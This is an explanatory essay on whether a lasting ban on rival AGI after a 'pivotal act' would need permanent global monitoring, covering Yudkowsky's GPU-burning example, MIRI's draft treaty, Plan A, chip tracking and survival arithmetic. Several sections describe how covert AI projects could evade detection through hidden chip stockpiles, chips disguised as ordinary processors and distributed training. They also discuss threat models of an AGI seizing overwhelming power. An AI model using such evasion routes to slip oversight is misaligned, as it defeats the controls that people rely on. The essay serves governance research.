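# Would a permanent ban on rival AGI require permanent worldwide monitoring?

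## What is a pivotal act, and what would a ban on rival AGI have to prevent?

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a pivotal act is a drastic one-time action, usually taken with the help of a powerful AI, that prevents others from building a catastrophic one. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Even people who take the idea seriously disagree about what would have to follow such an act. Factories can make new chips and researchers can rediscover old ideas, so a ban on rival systems may require someone to keep inspecting the world's computers, software and scientists for as long as the ban lasts. The burden of inspection would depend on what the ban forbids, how long it lasts, and whether the people under it have consented.

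### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across essentially all cognitive tasks, but researchers set different thresholds for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a system to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores it from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. The glossary of *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the threshold at roughly the median human. The difference matters for a ban, which has to define what it prohibits, because some systems would meet the second definition but not the first.

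Superintelligence, or ASI, is more advanced than AGI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define it as "AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They fear ASI far more than AGI, but they want to stop development before anyone has an AGI that can do AI research. Such a system could take over the work of improving AI, and the resulting loop might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years, so waiting for superintelligence before acting would leave very little time.

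The alignment problem is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers use the word "alignment" in several senses, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) begins with a modest one, in which an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users set. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that performed one great engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but that the field is not on course to achieve even that. Scher and colleagues explain that part of the difficulty is that engineers do not write an AI's behaviour by hand. An automated process sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can adjust them directly to give the system a chosen goal. Yudkowsky adds that a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave no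 survivors to try again. Many researchers are less worried. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

### The pivotal act

*AGI Ruin* explains why Yudkowsky thinks alignment research alone would not be enough. The chips that train and run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better methods, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build a dangerous system. He expects five other developers to reach that point within two years of the first. If all the powerful developers hold back together, they only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. A careful developer also gains nothing by building only a weak, harmless AI, because a careless one can build the strong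 version six months later.

On this argument, whoever has the first AGI must use it to stop the rest. Yudkowsky also denies that a weak AI could do this. If a system too weak to be dangerous could stop every rival, he sees no reason why people couldn't do it today without one. The act therefore requires a system that is powerful enough to kill everyone but that its makers have built so that it won't.

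Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which microscopic machines find and destroy every graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most of the calculation in modern AI. He does not advocate this, because the machines would have to work in the complicated open world, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He believes that every real candidate is currently politically unacceptable, so he names one he can disown. He calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power required. When someone offers a clever proposal for aligning AI, he asks whether it could align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs, and he finds that many proposals fail this test.

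The formal definition is broader than the example. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Until about 2021, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, but researchers have since reserved it for good events. Arbital calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it, and illustrates this with a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI products. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. An act that raised the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. An act that raised the chance of drawing a red ace from 50% to 51% would be well worth having, but not pivotal.

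By that definition, a pivotal act need not ban anything. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would still have to solve alignment, but they would have centuries of working time while their competitors had months. Another example is a drastic enhancement of human intelligence. The example relevant to a ban is a limited AGI that can "prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences". Arbital lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case, which is awkward if keeping the ban in force requires something similar.

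People often use the term more loosely than Arbital does. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* says that its author began hearing the term only in 2020, saw it spread after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and suspects that most people picked it up from context. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes the whole approach, defines a pivotal act in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* as a single, large, world-changing act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Critch would rather see many smaller acts by many people and institutions. He concedes that this requires more coordination, but thinks it may be more practicable and involve less extreme risk-taking. Yudkowsky's sympathisers also disagree about whether one act could ever suffice.

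### What goes into an AI

To stop rivals, a ban has to deny them something they need. Developers build today's leading systems from compute, algorithms and data.

Compute is computing power, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Most of it goes into training. A neural network is made of layers of simple units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, billions or trillions of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros.

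Of the things a developer needs, compute is the easiest to control physically, because chips come from a few factories, use electricity and sit in buildings. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US government commission on China prepared for Congress, notes that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to exploit this: controlling where the hardware goes, and altering the chips so that they restrict or report their own use.

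Algorithms are the methods a developer uses to turn compute and data into a capable model. They matter to a ban because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. *From AGI to ASI* defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute that a given level of performance requires, so algorithmic progress in this sense also includes better data. If a new method doubles efficiency, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train takes 5 × 10²³, and after ten such doublings it takes about a thousandth of the original amount. A limit on the size of training runs that was safe when it was set would then be far too high. Because algorithms have no physical location, a ban can act on their progress directly only through the people who do the research or the computer programs that increasingly help them.

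Data looks like the hardest input to control. Training sets draw on text, images and recordings from across the internet, and copies are widespread. Some data needs organised human labour, especially the labelled examples that developers use to refine a model, and the *International AI Safety Report* points out that rules on cross-border contracting can affect that stage. But developers are replacing some of this labour with synthetic data from other AI models or simulations.

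Training a model produces a file, called its weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, a process called inference, or train it further, without paying for the original training again. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Developers can also copy a model's abilities without the file through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have refined very capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot push past the best existing model, because it needs a teacher, but it lets others catch up cheaply.

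Inference also matters because recent gains have come increasingly from letting models work for longer on each problem, which takes compute when a model is used and not only when it is trained. A group with a good enough model and a large stock of chips could run many copies of it to do research on improving AI.

A ban on rival AGI would therefore have to prevent much more than a few giant training runs. Someone might reach the same capability with a smaller run and a better method, or start from stolen or published weights. They might also use permitted models for forbidden research.

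### Permanent or temporary, imposed or agreed

A permanent ban has no planned end date or exit condition, while a halt lasts only until a stated condition holds, such as a solution to the alignment problem. Most advocates of stopping AI want a halt. The public statement on superintelligence signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025 asked for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Arbital likewise says that an AI which blocked hostile superintelligences would, "in the nice case", do so "only temporarily". The card game includes a joker that stops all aces, red as well as black, from ever coming up, but Arbital describes that card as "not necessarily good".

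A ban may also be imposed by the owner of a powerful AI, who disables rivals without their consent, or agreed by states that sign a treaty and let each other check compliance. MIRI's scenarios include both. *Summary: AI governance to avoid extinction*, which summarises a paper MIRI published in May 2025, contrasts "Off Switch and Halt", in which nations cooperate to build the means of stopping AI development, with a "US National Project", in which the United States races to superintelligence and asserts control over AI development worldwide. MIRI favours the cooperative route, the only one of the paper's four trajectories that it expects to avoid catastrophe.

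Much of the detailed thinking about how to police a ban comes from two proposals for consensual, temporary bans. The older is a draft agreement, with full treaty text and commentary, that Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, prohibits some research and verifies compliance with both rules, while leaving today's AI applications in use. The agreement aims to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which the four think might take decades. They believe the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time, but they admit that the political will did not exist.

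The other is *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year story, offered as a recommendation and not a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that the two countries move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each can audit, then together raise a shared ceiling on capability. In the mid-2030s they pause once AIs match the best human minds, and spend years using those AIs to work on alignment.

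Neither design is a pivotal act, because neither has a single actor overpowering the others or starts with someone already having an AGI. Neither is meant to be permanent. Plan A forbids AGI only outside the monitored data centres. The AIs it permits in the mid-2030s would qualify as AGI under any of the definitions above, so it is not a ban on AGI in the ordinary sense.

The closest thing to an agreed permanent ban is Plan S, an alternative described in *AI 2040* in which the world stops making frontier AI more capable. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, calls it "a complete and permanent pause". But according to the passages quoted there, the best versions of Plan S acknowledge that the deal will end, and the six authors think even a good version might plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Still, in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo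 called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

| | Halt, until a stated condition holds | Permanent ban, with no planned end |
|---|---|---|
| **Imposed** | The limited AGI in Arbital's list that blocks hostile superintelligences for a time | No detailed design; the US National Project comes closest, if its control never lapsed |
| **Agreed** | The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues; Plan A from the AI Futures Project | No detailed design; Plan S comes closest, if nobody ever ended it |

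A permanent ban on rivals belongs in the right-hand column, which nobody has worked out in as much detail as the two treaty designs. Evidence from those designs needs adjusting before it applies to an imposed ban. Under a treaty, governments declare their chips and admit inspectors, at least in principle. After an imposed ban, the enforcer would have to find the chips without that help, perhaps against resistance, and keep finding them long after the few decades that Scher and colleagues planned for. But an enforcer who had just carried out a pivotal act would probably own an AGI and could use it for the monitoring.

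## Why would a single act not be enough?

Destroying the world's AI chips would stop AGI development on the day it happened. The doubt concerns the years that follow. The case for continued monitoring has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The knowledge of how to build an AGI survives the act.
2. People can rebuild the hardware.
3. Some actors will still want an AGI.
4. One success anywhere ends the ban.
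5. So the ban lasts only while someone can detect new attempts and stop them.

The conclusion requires someone to be able to monitor for rival AGI. It does not specify who that would be, whether people or machines would do the watching, or how much of ordinary life they would have to see.

### What supporters and critics say about the aftermath

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch responds to an argument he has heard from dozens of people, that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. He accepts the danger but rejects the plan. He thinks a company could show its alarming early results to influential outsiders, who would help regulate the technology. He also warns that a company planning sabotage will frighten its rivals into racing. These objections concern who acts and how, and most would hold even if one strike were enough.

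Some of his readers doubted that a single act would be enough. One commenter asked what the AGI team should do after melting the GPUs, since every government would treat the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories and carry on in a more hostile world. Another replied that melting the GPUs "would not actually be a pivotal act" without some way to prevent new ones, and gave two rough examples of how an AGI might do that: propaganda that wins governments over, or nanomachines that keep destroying GPUs and are extremely hard to eradicate. The first commenter answered that this was the point, because any real pivotal act would turn the team into an AGI-powered world government, and added that engineers would find ways around whatever definition of a GPU the nanomachines used.

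Yudkowsky agrees that the effect has to persist. He has written that nanomachines would count if they melted the GPU farms and then prevented anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, because that would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". The machines would have to "surveil all of Earth and find the GPU farms". His standard example of a single act therefore includes a worldwide search with no end date, though without human inspectors. In the same discussion, a participant predicted that the nearest government would arrest the team and confiscate its AGI. Yudkowsky conceded that he did not know how to solve this problem, but thought it looked a lot less impossible than alignment. He counts the work of keeping the situation stable afterwards as part of the difficulty of the act.

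One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that "melt the GPUs" meant an ongoing effort, after a reader of *AGI Ruin* had taken it to mean a one-time event. The defender said that if Iceland did it, for example, Iceland would need some way to keep other countries from bombing its AGI project, and would have to keep destroying new GPUs until humanity had worked out what to do next. The reader concluded that "melt the GPUs" was a very bad description of such a plan, and that anyone who could carry it out safely could almost immediately set up a permanent security service against misaligned AI.

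None of this explains how the enforcer would find a hidden project. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a supporter of pivotal acts made a gentler proposal. An AGI would help to run human thinkers as software, as in Arbital's brain-scanning example, and thousands of copies of them would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. In a separate exchange, a defender of Yudkowsky's position described the lasting pause that a pivotal act should produce as an ongoing process started by one fast action. A critic replied that the monitoring proposal seemed much more reasonable than burning all the GPUs, but was "still fuzzy on the details" of how anyone would uncover every potential project in time.

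### How well the premises hold

A strike on hardware leaves papers, code and researchers' memories untouched. Google has published the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, and it cannot be withdrawn from circulation. Some knowledge would fade, however. Plan A distinguishes methods that spread easily, such as a new architecture, from those that do not, such as huge libraries of training exercises or techniques that work only at large scale. A rebuilt industry would have to recreate much of the second kind, which would lengthen the delay. But the people starting again would know that advanced AI could be built and roughly how to build it.

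They could also rebuild the hardware, since people have built it before. How long that would take is uncertain, and depends on whether the strike also destroyed the machines in chip factories and the firms that make them. Forum user snimu, in *All of snimu's Comments + Replies*, doubts that they would even need GPUs, and calls destroying them "a stalling tactic, not a winning strategy". Ordinary processors (CPUs) can already run models that were state of the art less than ten years ago, and both processors and algorithms keep improving. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that someone has to train a large model before anyone can shrink it to run on a CPU, and that GPUs were about 20 times better for this work. If the computation needed for a given result halves every 16 months, closing that gap would take roughly six years. Gwern expected it to take decades, because researchers had achieved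 that rate of improvement by experimenting on GPUs. The two disagree about how long the delay would last, but neither claims it would be permanent.

A single act would not be enough if anyone still wanted to build an AGI afterwards, because one determined government or company could break the ban at any time over the following century. In the discussion of Plan A, one commenter argued that governments frightened enough to dismantle their own chip industries would not try to cheat. Another answered that fear only affects where they set the limit. Each side would still gain from an AI slightly stronger than the agreement allowed, and so have a reason to break it. The reply was that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by cheating. That is true, but it helps little with an imposed ban, because the countries under it have made no such commitment.

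The claim that one success ends the ban is the weakest of the four. A hidden group that trains an AGI has broken the ban, but it has not yet defeated the enforcer. The commenter who trusted governments not to cheat also argued that in a world without much computing or robotics, a clever AI would probably have to build robots, factories and weapons before it could threaten anyone, and that other countries would notice and bomb them. Yudkowsky would disagree, since *AGI Ruin* holds that a sufficiently capable system could easily gain overwhelming power without human infrastructure. The group might also publish its model's weights before anyone stopped it. A more accurate premise would be that one success ends the ban unless the enforcer contains it in time. The enforcer would then have a second chance, but only if it watches for the consequences of a successful project as well as for the project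 itself.

### Buying time

Yudkowsky wants the GPUs gone only until an "unlock", when people have solved alignment or made themselves intelligent enough to solve it. On this view the act begins a halt, and monitoring can stop when the halt ends. Gwern similarly argues against snimu that a test requiring safety until the sun becomes a red giant is too strict to be useful. Arbital's definition does mention a billion years, but it requires only that the act make a difference that far ahead, and a 50-year delay could do that if people used the time well.

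The enforcer would still have to monitor until then, possibly for a long time. One participant in the Plan A discussion thought that raising children's intelligence by engineering the genes they inherit was quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. The children would then need about two decades to grow up before they could do research.

The monitoring may also have to continue after the halt. Even if researchers solve alignment, a careless or malicious group can ignore the solution. One of Yudkowsky's defenders expects that individuals will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a mass-market personal computer. In that case, the monitoring could stop only if the aligned AIs built after the halt can protect everyone from unaligned ones. If they can't, the halt only postpones the decision to make the monitoring permanent.

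### Dismantling the chip supply chain

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks the world could avoid monitoring people at all by getting rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, published in April 2026, he argues that this could work because progress in AI depends on trillions of dollars of investment in hardware. He offers it as a third option in response to a documentary that gives its viewers two: a government that spies on everything they do, or terrorists who kill billions with biological weapons.

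A commenter on Plan A described a version in which China, the United States and its allies would destroy a large part of their existing GPUs, the chip factories, the most advanced chip-printing machines and the equipment for making those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that their shared know-how disappeared. After that, governments would mainly have to check that nobody was building a new advanced factory, which the commenter thought would be much easier than restricting dangerous progress in algorithms.

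A member of the Plan A team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would matter more. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox explain that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects, but there would be no open projects once the supply chain was gone. The team member imagined a covert project with 100,000 GPUs that had made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient between 2030 and 2040, and was a few years from automating AI research. The commenter put the chance that spies would expose such a project at over 70%, and added that GPUs probably mostly break after about five years of use. If that is right, a hidden stockpile is most dangerous in the first decade, although a patient group could keep some of its chips in storage.

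The stockpile might not be large. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the American and Chinese governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of those chips are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments could trace the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia. But the estimate assumes a treaty under which both governments order their own firms, and those of dependent states, to cooperate. Anyone imposing a ban without such a treaty could not count on that cooperation.

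Dismantling the supply chain would greatly reduce the monitoring needed but not eliminate it. For some years, inspectors could watch a few kinds of factory and leave researchers and programmers alone. This would work only while an AGI still needed advanced chips, and better algorithms would gradually reduce the number it needed. If the ban was still in force after that, it would require harder kinds of monitoring, such as watching researchers and programmers.

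### Repeated strikes and altered hardware

An enforcer might prefer to do nothing between strikes and repeat the act when necessary. Critch suggests something close to this. He thinks humanity should develop weapons that disable hardware, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, and keep them for emergencies like an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation's project. He does not want AGI companies planning to build them. Yudkowsky called the proposal obviously impossible in real life. He thought it would be vastly simpler to ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them, and he challenged Critch to start with that.

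Even if governments did build such weapons, they would have to watch for emergencies to know when to fire them. Striking on a timetable would avoid that, but it would still require monitoring. If rebuilding the chips and training an AGI took at least ten years, an enforcer could destroy every large cluster every nine years without knowing what anyone was doing with them. It would have to locate the clusters, though, and keep checking that the ten-year figure was right.

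A lasting change to the hardware seems more promising, but it would only postpone the need for factory inspections by about the lifetime of a chip. One opponent of universal surveillance strongly prefers the idea, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, of subtly modifying all GPUs so that they can no longer train an AGI. Chips wear out, and someone would have to inspect factories to make sure that every replacement carried the same modification.

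Persistent nanomachines would not need the factories' cooperation. Gwern reads Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" as a continuing process of this kind. But chip designers could study which features the machines were looking for and build an AI chip that passed for an ordinary processor. When a participant in one of the discussions with Yudkowsky raised this, the answer was that anyone who could release such machines could also take whatever further steps were necessary. That may be true, but the enforcer would first have to notice the disguised chips. The nanomachines would themselves be a monitoring system that examined every computer on Earth. Most people would never see it working, so the monitoring would be better hidden than under any of the other proposals for avoiding it.

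### Protection without a ban

The remaining possibility is to let rivals build what they like and rely on a stronger AI for protection. The critic who asked how anyone would uncover hidden projects takes roughly this view, arguing that governments and large companies would keep a sizeable lead over individuals. They could therefore contain a dangerous AGI after someone had built it, by exposing its plans and denying it resources. Participants in the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* call this kind of defence an "AI immune system". Yudkowsky objects that it also includes steps that are not politically possible today.

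Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, concludes that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it act, and the defenders may lack resources. Sometimes the only sure defence is to prevent the bad AGI from existing, which again requires a ban. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve these problems. The options he considers feasible are extreme, and include forcibly preventing all AGIs, building a massive defence system, and giving the job of defence to a friendly AGI that its makers can no longer correct.

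Making the world very hard to damage is still the only approach that could remove the need for monitoring altogether. A commenter under Critch's essay compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. Nobody in an immune population has to search for the infected. Similarly, if an AI could protect the world this well, its owner could ignore rival projects. Nobody has described how an AI would do this, and Byrnes's reasons for pessimism suggest that a defence would have to look constantly for attacks. The owner would then have to monitor the whole world for the effects of AGI, which could be a broader task than monitoring for chips.

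### The arithmetic of permanence

Suppose there is a chance *p* each year that someone builds an AGI without the enforcer noticing. If *p* is the same every year and no year affects any other, the ban survives *T* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, because it has to survive each year.

| Yearly chance of an undetected success | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
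| 1% | 90% | 67% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

A small annual risk of failure becomes large over a century. If a ban had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a two-in-three chance of lasting the four decades needed to raise a more intelligent generation, but a ban meant to be permanent would probably fail within 70 years. With any constant annual risk above zero, the chance that the ban survives approaches zero over time.

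The yearly risk, *p*, is the product of three probabilities: that someone makes a serious attempt, that it escapes detection, and that it then succeeds. If there is one serious attempt every 20 years, the detection rate is the 70% that the commenter on Plan A suggested, and half of undetected attempts succeed, then *p* is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.75%, and the ban has a 47% chance of lasting a century. To raise that chance to 90%, the enforcer would have to detect about 96% of attempts.

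These inputs are only illustrative. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. It also models a treaty rather than an imposed ban.

The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant. The risk would probably be lowest just after the act, with the factories in ruins, and could then rise as people rebuilt them and found better methods. If it starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every 20 years, the ban has a 41% chance of lasting a century, compared with 90% if the risk stays at 0.1%. If the enforcer improves faster than the evaders, the risk could fall instead. A yearly risk that starts at 1% and halves every 20 years gives the ban about a 75% chance of never failing. In general, a ban can last forever only if the yearly risks shrink fast enough that their sum over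 all future years is finite. Maintaining the same standard of monitoring would not achieve that unless attempts to break the ban died out.

The risks in different years are also not independent. A world war or a collapse of the enforcer's government would raise the risk for many years, and a blind spot that let one project through would probably let others through too. But catching one group might deter the next.

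Finally, nobody would know the value of *p*. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, but the chance of the ban lasting a century is 53%, well above the 37% in the table, because most of that chance comes from the case where *p* is 0.1%. Each decade that the ban lasted would be evidence for the lower value, but only weak evidence, since a hidden project that has not yet finished looks the same from outside as no project.

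## What would inspecting the world's AI hardware involve?

An enforcer would probably concentrate on computer hardware, because it is the easiest of AI's inputs to control. The enforcer would have to count existing chips, gather them into known sites, track every new chip from its factory, check what the known chips are doing, and search for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project give the fullest accounts of how to do this, but both assume a temporary arrangement reached by agreement. Anyone imposing a permanent ban would have to do the same work with much less help.

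### Why hardware is the easiest thing to watch

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips. Astral Codex Ten notes that these factories and the companies that design the chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. The US and Chinese governments could therefore order every producer to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check.

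The chips are also expensive. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* prices one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at $40,000. Hundreds of cheaper chips are a poor substitute, because they have too little memory and lose time passing data to each other. As long as that remains true, inspectors can ignore phones and laptops.

Large projects also use a lot of electricity. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading machines contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. The compute behind the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and the United Nations advisers expect developers to depend on it even more as systems become more capable. If they are right, inspecting hardware will remain a good way to find these projects, though better methods that need fewer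 chips would make it less effective.

Other uses of AI would be much harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A ban on building AGI could exempt most of those devices but would have to cover military data centres.

### The limits in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, but smaller runs would not. They would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is hardware that performs as well as one H100, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

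The limit on chips supports the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a well-run project might achieve half that rate. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster of the largest legal size, sixteen H100s, would perform 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. It would reach the lower training threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, but it would need about four years, most of its chips' working life, to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

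| H100s running at half speed | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

The times in the table assume that chips lose no speed by working together, which is optimistic for the largest clusters.

These thresholds are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much training as the draft would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting them too high could be disastrous. The governments running the agreement could change the thresholds later.

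backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew attention to a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. backslashN took this as very bad news for any plan that depends on monitoring compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to matter. Another forum user replied that the statement covers only most of the models and that the strongest ones may have used more. As the table shows, 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under a month, but a cluster of that size is still hard to hide because it needs as much electricity as a city.

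### Counting the chips and gathering them together

A census could start with manufacturers' sales records and a law requiring owners to report their chips. Inspectors would then visit each data centre to count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They would need permission to enter, or the power to enter without it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that governments could begin such visits immediately because they require no new technology.

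Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. The narrow supply chain makes chips easier to follow, and chips are closer to the AI work that an agreement regulates. Inspectors may find it hard to detect a secret data centre. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a site with only a few thousand chips can matter. A list of all chips would cover small sites that a list of large buildings would miss.

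Public information would not be enough for the census. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses a data set of more than 500 machines compiled from public sources, and estimates that these are only 10–20% of the AI supercomputers in existence. The rest would have to come from private records, which governments can demand from their own companies. An enforcer that was not a government, or that needed records from companies outside its jurisdiction, would have to get them by pressure or theft.

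Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is already in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, which would limit the disruption from gathering the chips together. Under the draft treaty, owners of smaller clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move the chips into monitored facilities or split the clusters up. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

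Known sites are also easier to attack. The AI Futures Project wants them to be, and describes its Plan A as deliberately entering "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. Someone imposing a ban could destroy other countries' chips without exposing their own to the same threat, so governments under the ban would have a strong reason to keep some of their chips off the list.

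### Following new chips

Inspectors in the chip factories would count the chips made there and check that they met any agreed specification. Someone would then have to track each new chip to its data centre and make sure it stayed there. If an agreement had closed a factory, satellite images and electricity use could show whether it stayed closed.

Chips could help by reporting their own location. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send a question to the chip and time the answer. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back after one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart think manufacturers would first have to make chips more resistant to tampering, because the method depends on the key staying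 secret.

Nvidia is introducing a commercial version. The company will require cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool, and will send people to check their sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). The tool covers 100,000 GPUs so far, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The same article quotes an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not which building it is in.

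Over a long ban, tracking new chips would matter more than counting the existing ones. If factories make *N* H100-equivalents a year, a fraction *f* of them goes missing, and each chip lasts *L* years, the hidden stock grows until chips wear out as fast as they go missing, at *f* × *N* × *L*. If factories made 50 million a year, one in a thousand went missing and each lasted five years, the hidden stock would settle at 250,000, even if inspectors had found every chip on the first day. If the factories closed, the hidden chips would gradually wear out without being replaced. This is a large part of the case for dismantling the supply chain, and that case is stronger for a permanent ban than for a halt of a few years.

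### Checking what the chips are doing

The simplest thing to verify is that a data centre has been switched off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the technical tools for checking what a data centre is running are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would allow the data centres to reopen, but an enforcer prepared to deprive the world of its present AI services could do without them.

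If the data centres stay open, inspectors have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. One approach is to make the hardware bad at training. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips used to answer questions in text send and receive comparatively little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Such a group could still serve users but contribute little to a large training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see the owner's code.

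MIRI's draft treaty, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, would allow inspectors to go further. *Article VII* would let the inspection agency limit a chip's connections, the speed of its calculations and memory, and the precision of its arithmetic. The agency would treat clusters differently depending on how likely their owners were to use them for AI.

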